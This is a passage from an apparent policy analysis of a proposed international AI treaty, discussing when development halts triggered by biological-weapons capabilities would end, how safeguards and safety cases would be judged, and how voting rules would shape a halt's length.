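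A delay would make this less tempting. If any change that made a tier harder to reach took effect only after 12 months, Anthropic's February and May 2026 revisions would not have applied to Mythos 5 in June. The treaty body would have used the March 2025 wording, which the model probably met. The drawback is that a bad definition would also last another year, so the parties might want a faster route for changes they all support.

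### What would end each halt?

According to METR's comparison of company policies, the usual condition for halting development is that a model gains a dangerous capability before the safeguards for it are ready. A halt would then naturally end when those safeguards are ready. A halt that lasted until the capability disappeared would be permanent, unless the original finding was wrong, because a model that can help someone make a weapon will still be able to do so a year later.

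OpenAI and Anthropic offer two ways to decide this. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any leading reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI admits that making one as rigorous for AI will be hard. Anthropic will instead extend its current delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). A treaty could require both a safety case and a review date, but someone other than the developer would need to judge the case.

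**Under the novice clause**, the treaty body could decide whether to end a halt by repeating the laboratory trial that started it. One group would use the model as the public would get it, with every safeguard on. The safeguards would pass if that group did no better, within an agreed margin, than people with the tools available in 2021. The body would also need evidence that the model would be hard to steal, and the parties would have to stop developers from publishing its parameters. Going by Active Site's schedule, all this would take at least eight months.

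But the next model would almost certainly reach the novice tier too, triggering another halt. To avoid halting for every new model, the parties would have to turn the novice clause into a standing licensing system, under which developers could train a stronger model only after showing that their safeguards work.

**Under the expert clause**, the halt would probably last much longer, because the safeguards would have to hold against well-funded teams and perhaps states, and filters can't reliably tell a weapons scientist's questions from a vaccine researcher's. Anthropic recommends that developers at this tier set their security according to the strongest likely attackers outside any credible international regime. On that view, a credible treaty would reduce the security required, because its members would no longer count as threats. Discounting them seems optimistic for biology, since US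 intelligence agencies think several states probably keep biological weapons programmes despite a treaty prohibiting them.

Better public defences, such as faster vaccine development, could also justify ending the halt. These would take years to build, and governments would find it hard to judge when they were good enough. A review board could set targets in advance, such as a maximum time for producing a vaccine against an unfamiliar virus, so that ending the halt didn't depend wholly on new negotiations.

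Under the staged clause, the release duties would end for each model once its safeguards passed the tests. The halt would end under the same conditions as in the expert clause. Developers and inspectors might need less time, though, because they would already have practice building and judging safeguards at the novice tier.

The voting rule could decide how long a halt lasts, whatever the conditions. If lifting the halt requires unanimity, a single country that benefits from it can prolong it indefinitely. If every party must agree to renew the halt every six months, a single country that wants to resume training can end it, even if no safeguard has improved. Requiring a large majority that includes both the United States and China would still give each of them a veto, so the parties would have to decide whether they feared a halt that lasts too long more than one that ends too soon.
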